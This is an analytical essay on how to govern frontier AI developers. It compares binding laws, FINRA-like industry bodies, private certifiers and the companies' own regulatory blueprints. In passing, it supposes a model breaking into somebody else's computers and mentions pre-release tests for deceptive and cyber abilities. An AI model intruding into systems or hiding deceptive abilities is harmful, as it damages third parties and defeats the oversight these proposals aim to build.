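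Good intentions may not be a sufficient legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work, but the Court held that it couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was bad for public safety.

Not all joint safety work carries this risk. Courts usually accept industry standards that leave each company free to compete, so the common scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google is probably safe. A joint pause in development or a joint refusal to deal with a careless developer would be much riskier, though these agreements would do the most to stop a race.

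A binding rule largely avoids the competition law problem, because each company is obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from competition law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. But companies could use a broad exemption to keep prices high or hold back new competitors, so someone would have to supervise their agreements.

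### Developers that the law doesn't reach

A law can bind companies that would never sign a pledge, but only within its jurisdiction. Opponents of regulation often argue that binding American companies is pointless, or even harmful, while Chinese ones remain free. To see how far this is true, we can add a third firm to the example, based outside the law's jurisdiction, that skips the safeguard and takes 3 from each of the other two.

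If the law makes both home firms adopt the safeguard, each earns 10 − 2 − 3 − 4 = 1, while the foreign firm earns 12. Without the law, all three firms would skip the safeguard, and each would end up with 10 − 12 = −2. The home firms are better off with the law, even though the foreign firm earns more than they do, because the law prevents two of the three skips. This would stop being true if the foreign firm took more than 6 from each of them.

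Foreign competition makes the law harder to enforce. A home firm that broke it would now earn 5 instead of 1, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 4 to deter a breach. If one breach in four is detected, the fine would have to exceed 16.

Laws can also reach some foreign developers. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates in New York, wherever its developer is based, and the EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, so foreign companies that want customers in those places have to comply. But a fine may not deter a developer with no business in New York or Europe, and if that developer releases open-weight models, defensive measures against those models are still necessary.

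It is also hard to tell which models a threshold covers. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the US threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around 15 between the EU and US thresholds. The count is surely incomplete, because many developers don't publish how much computing power they used. A regulator that relied on public estimates could miss some of the most capable models.

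### Small firms and regulatory capture

Legislators protected small firms mainly by exempting them. A developer with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but the main fines in both state laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would risk much less.

This protection leaves a gap in coverage. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The EU's AI Office can add such a model to the list. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

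The paperwork seems manageable for the companies the laws cover. The National Law Review advises developers to prepare five things for the RAISE Act: an assessment of whether the law applies, a list of what they must publish, a plan for handling incidents, a calendar of filings and a file of evidence. This will take some legal work, but it shouldn't delay a model by much. Audits or mandatory review would cost more, and a long queue for review would also make the public wait longer for useful models.

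The history of SB 53 looks more like industry making a rule ineffective than like the regulatory capture by big labs that David Sacks alleges. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups opposed it and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it. Legislators then removed the audits and cut the fine, and the committee's analysis says they did so to address the opponents' concerns. CSIS finds the same pattern in other states, where the strictest bills failed and those that resembled existing industry practice passed.

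It's hard to say whether this was capture or an ordinary compromise. Some of the opponents' objections may have been reasonable, and a stronger bill might have failed as SB 1047 did. A weak law can also become stronger later. New York's office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, and Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped.

### Speed and technical knowledge

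Companies can revise their own rules much faster than legislators can revise laws. Anthropic revised its framework several times in 2026, while the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations dates from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. A detailed law could easily require tests that no longer measure anything useful.

SB 53 avoids this by leaving the content to the companies, who can update it whenever they like. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, sees this as arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but objects to leaving them to the companies that have to follow them.

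Some duties need little technical detail and won't go out of date soon. A legislature doesn't have to understand how a model works to require companies to report when one of their models breaks into somebody else's computers. It needs more expertise to decide which tests a model should pass before release, and the answer may change within months.

Governments are also short of people who can judge what companies send them. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York has set up a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. Its budget is small next to a frontier lab's, but METR's review of Anthropic suggests that a few outsiders can find important problems if they have good access.

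The RAISE Act doesn't expressly give New York that access. Its office can demand more reports, but a company can apparently refuse to let the centre examine an unreleased model. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, although it may first have to establish that its powers cover a model that isn't on the market yet.

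## Can industry write the standards while government enforces them?

It can, and American stockbrokers have worked this way for decades. Their industry pays for a body that writes rules, inspects firms and punishes offenders, while a federal agency approves the rules and hears appeals. The system's great strength is that no firm can legally trade without joining. Most similar plans for AI don't say clearly what would happen to a developer that refused to join. The AI companies' own plans for a federal law differ on whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

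### How FINRA works

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Proposals to create one for AI usually cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA.

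In the Lawfare article *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) explains how the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, divides the work with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every brokerage firm and broker has to belong to FINRA. Industry fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months but is still much faster than Congress usually revises a law.

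FINRA also examines firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. (INPO, the nuclear industry's body, has no such legal powers and depends on insurers and the nuclear regulator instead.)

However, FINRA can't impose its harshest penalty, expulsion, without review by the SEC. On those grounds, three federal judges blocked it from expelling a firm in November 2024, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*. The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can hand to a private body, so an AI equivalent would probably also need a government agency to review its decisions. That could be a problem if the body had to stop a dangerous model within hours.

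### Complaints from investors, brokers and free-market critics

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), ten seats belong to the industry, one to the chief executive and the rest to members of the public. The public majority grew out of a 1990s scandal in which dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. FINRA's predecessor owned Nasdaq and was also supposed to police the dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that the predecessor had enforced some rules inadequately and that the dealers had undue influence over it. The SEC then required the predecessor to include public and other non-industry representatives in its governance.

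On 2 November 2026, FINRA filed a plan to shrink its board and give the industry a majority again, with one or two more industry members than public members, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026) reports. FINRA argues that it gave up Nasdaq in 2006, that its professional staff control enforcement decisions, and that its audit committee would keep a public majority. These are fair points, and the SEC can still reject the plan. But anyone copying FINRA for AI should expect the industry to ask for more control once the original scandal is well in the past.

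Lawyers who represent investors think the industry has too much influence over FINRA. In *FINRA Governance Review*, Stoltmann and Edwards argued that the board's structure gave the industry substantial control even without a majority. PIABA, an association of these lawyers, calls FINRA "worth fixing" in *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA’s Systematic Problems* (2026), but accuses it of neglecting investor protection for years.

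Free-market critics have almost the opposite complaint. In *Reforming FINRA*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burton (2017) considers FINRA largely unaccountable to either the industry or the public, and says people lack the legal protections against it that they normally have against a government regulator. In *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, written before she became an SEC commissioner, Peirce argues that FINRA isn't really self-regulation, because the government enforces its control over its members.

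The enforcement figures are inconclusive. FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than the year before, while actions against small firms rose by 27% to 103, according to an analysis that The Daily Upside cites. Small firms have long suspected that FINRA treats them more harshly than large ones. The article also cites a study in which about 30% of sanctioned brokers remained active in the industry within two years, and firms that hired them had a 25% higher rate of later misconduct. Thomas notes that the SEC has repeatedly compared this model with the alternatives and concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture.

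### Google's FARO and the Lawfare proposal

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, citing precedents including FINRA and the power-grid body. Companies that had developed a frontier model would become members. The threshold for a frontier model could start at 10²⁶ computing operations, as in the state laws, until experts replaced it with a test of what a model can do, such as whether it gives meaningful help with cyberattacks. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and an existing department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy could supervise FARO. Because industry would fund it, FARO could pay salaries high enough to attract AI experts.

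At first, FARO would mostly oversee procedure. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Audits against common technical standards would begin once those standards exist. In its early years, FARO would add little to California's SB 53 except the audit and the attestation.

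It's also unclear how compulsory this would be. Google describes the precedents it cites as bodies that enforce binding rules, but it names no penalty for a developer that fails or refuses an audit. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

Hassabis's own plan, published three weeks later, is clearer that its reviews should eventually become compulsory. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). But in September the White House settled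 for a voluntary agreement.

Thomas's April proposal is the closest to FINRA. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or revenue, to join a single body, the Frontier Model Forum, which at the time included every major frontier lab except xAI. The Forum could set minimum testing periods, require outside audits and make companies spend a minimum share of revenue on safety.

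In Thomas's example, a company whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the forum did nothing. Such a law would also remove the competition law problem.

The weakest part of this plan is the board, on which every member firm would have a seat. FINRA's 3,000 firms share ten industry seats, so few of them vote directly on their own rules. An AI body might have only a dozen members, all voting on their own rules, and outvoting them would take 13 independent directors. Thomas recognises that a small membership concentrates power, and wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. But a dozen companies are much easier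 to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws a more cautious lesson from finance. He accepts a narrow role for such bodies in AI but does not want them to replace public oversight. Thomas's plan includes that oversight, though its value would depend on whether the new agency had enough expertise to challenge the companies' rules.

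### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining one would be voluntary, with legal protection as the incentive. If a developer joined and met the body's standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages under tort law.

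Ball wants several certifiers because nobody yet knows which approach works best, and competition could reveal it. They would examine whole companies instead of individual models, since developers now change their models almost weekly and legal definitions of a frontier model quickly go out of date. Examining companies would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

Competing certifiers have a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose customers. In Thomas's account of this kind of scheme, the government can withdraw a certifier's licence after one member company's safety lapse, and every member then loses its protection. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lax certifier. Thomas notes that this works poorly when a certifier has only a few members, because they put little peer pressure on each other.

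Protection from lawsuits may also be too small a reward where the danger is greatest. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of a customer using its model to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year. But victims can't collect more than the company is worth, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $100 million a year. It would pay up to that much for the protection, so it would turn down a certifier whose safeguards cost $300 million a year, even if they removed the whole risk. If courts would hold the developer responsible in only one case in four, the protection is worth $25 million a year.

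A company that joins also loses one reason to prevent misuse. In this example, it no longer has $100 million a year at stake, so the certifier's standards have to make up for the lost incentive. Ball's scheme is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms, which a company could expect to pay for in full, than to a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

The version of California's SB 813 pending in April 2026 proposed a similar idea. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", whose approval could give a developer some protection from liability. Thomas objects that joining would be voluntary and that AI companies would have no direct role in setting the standards. The lack of a direct role could equally count in the bill's favour, since companies would have less influence over the rules they had to meet.

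### Who could stop a release under the companies' plans?

OpenAI and Anthropic want the federal government itself to do more of the work. Their plans differ mostly in what happens after a model does badly on a test.

| Plan | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026** | A federal centre, with certified outside assessors | Only the developer |
| **Anthropic's framework, June 2026** | A regime modelled on aviation safety | The government, which could also reverse a release |
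| **Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026** | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Dario Amodei's proposals, November 2026** | Outside testers and evaluators inside the labs | The government, which could block risky training |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers of the most capable models to have them evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the existing federal testing centre. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Publication would put some pressure on developers, because a company that ignored a public warning would look reckless if an accident followed.

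The plan also gives CAISI a deadline. If CAISI misses it, even for lack of staff, the company can release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line review for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time and needs 30 days for each, so it can handle about 24 a year, but companies submit 40. With a strict deadline, 16 models would go on sale without a full evaluation. If companies had to wait instead, the backlog after a year would take eight months to clear. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore put the public at risk under a deadline, while under a compulsory wait it would delay companies and their customers, giving them a good reason to press Congress to expand CAISI.

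OpenAI's caution is partly reasonable, since CAISI is new and would have to earn trust before it could sensibly hold a veto. A more serious weakness is that the duty to report incidents covers "deployed models". That might have excluded the attack on Hugging Face six weeks later, since OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The blueprint asks certified assessors to examine how labs use models internally, but they would inform policymakers and have no power to stop anything.

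Anthropic's position has changed more than once. Khan describes its June framework as a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's. The October bill retreated from that framework, but in November Amodei again asked for a strong government power. Anthropic may have drafted the bill around what it thought Congress would pass, but a company's draft bill is better evidence of what it will settle for than an essay by its chief executive. Amodei's proposal is the only one of the four that clearly covers a model before anyone plans to release it.

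The government may already be stopping releases without any of these plans. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If this is right, developers have a selfish reason to want a law with published tests, because they would at least know what they had to pass.

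OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework is in place. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them too, and Google wants the federal government to take the lead on national security. Khan warns that Congress could cancel SB 53 in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace it, leaving little protection in between. Congress could avoid this gap by letting the state laws lapse only when the federal tests are running.

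### RAND's ratings of four regimes

The RAND study of security rules in other industries also compared four regimes for AI. Mitch and colleagues rated each on how much security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how well it would avoid burdening the industry. The last column here reverses that third rating, so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Regime | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
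| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval needed to sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Voluntary certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, because none of the regimes exists yet for AI. The ratings cover only how well developers secure their models against theft, misuse and compromise, not whether a model is safe to release.

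The top rating depends on the government regime working as designed, with inspections, its own attempts to break into developers' systems and the power to suspend operations. Compulsory regimes can also lapse, as the rules for chemical plants did, and an underfunded government regime could easily do worse than a well-run industry one.

A body like FINRA doesn't fit any of the four rows. Firms would have to join, just as they would have to obey government standards, but industry would help write the rules, as it does in voluntary certification. Compliance would probably be good, but the level of security would depend heavily on who controlled the board. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should rest mainly on how dangerous AI could become. People who expect catastrophic risks have reason to accept the heavy burden of the first row, but others may prefer a lighter regime.

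### Paying the auditor, seeing the model and refusing to take part

Under Google's plan, each lab would hire its own auditor. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts in the US government, compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for their securities' ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. OpenAI's annual auditors would have the same conflict of interest, but CAISI would not. Khan notes that because there are only about five frontier labs, having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private market of assessors.

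Industry money is less of a problem if companies can't choose who receives it. In Thomas's plan, they would pay compulsory fees to the body, as brokers do to FINRA. But if five labs each supplied a fifth of the budget, displeasing any one of them would matter far more to the body than displeasing a single broker matters to FINRA. Nguyen and colleagues would spend AI companies' money on shared testing tools and none of it on writing the standards. They would have institutions with a record of serving the public do the evaluations.

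Independent auditors still need access to developers' information. At present, developers grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Google would give auditors standard documents, such as companies' summaries of their models. The audited company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to FARO in confidence. These limits protect trade secrets and details of security flaws, but an auditor with only those documents would have struggled to find what METR found in Anthropic's internal data. Amodei's evaluators, working inside the labs, would see much more.

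A body with good enough access to test every lab's unreleased models would soon hold many national security secrets and become a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA's inspections have never produced such secrets. They suggest deciding in advance which results to publish, which to share only with the lab and which to classify. They would also put access and several years of funding into one agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

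The designs differ most in what would happen to a developer that refused to take part. A developer that stayed out of Ball's scheme would only give up its protection from lawsuits. OpenAI wants enforceable penalties but doesn't specify them. It would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not had a recognised evaluation. That ban would hurt a company with large government contracts but not one that sells mainly to the public. Thomas's body could fine a lab, suspend its model or, in extreme cases, stop the lab from operating, which is close to what FINRA can do to a broker.

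Even that power is more limited than FINRA's. A suspended broker has to stop trading, because customers need a registered firm to trade for them, but suspending an open-weight model would not remove the copies already in circulation.
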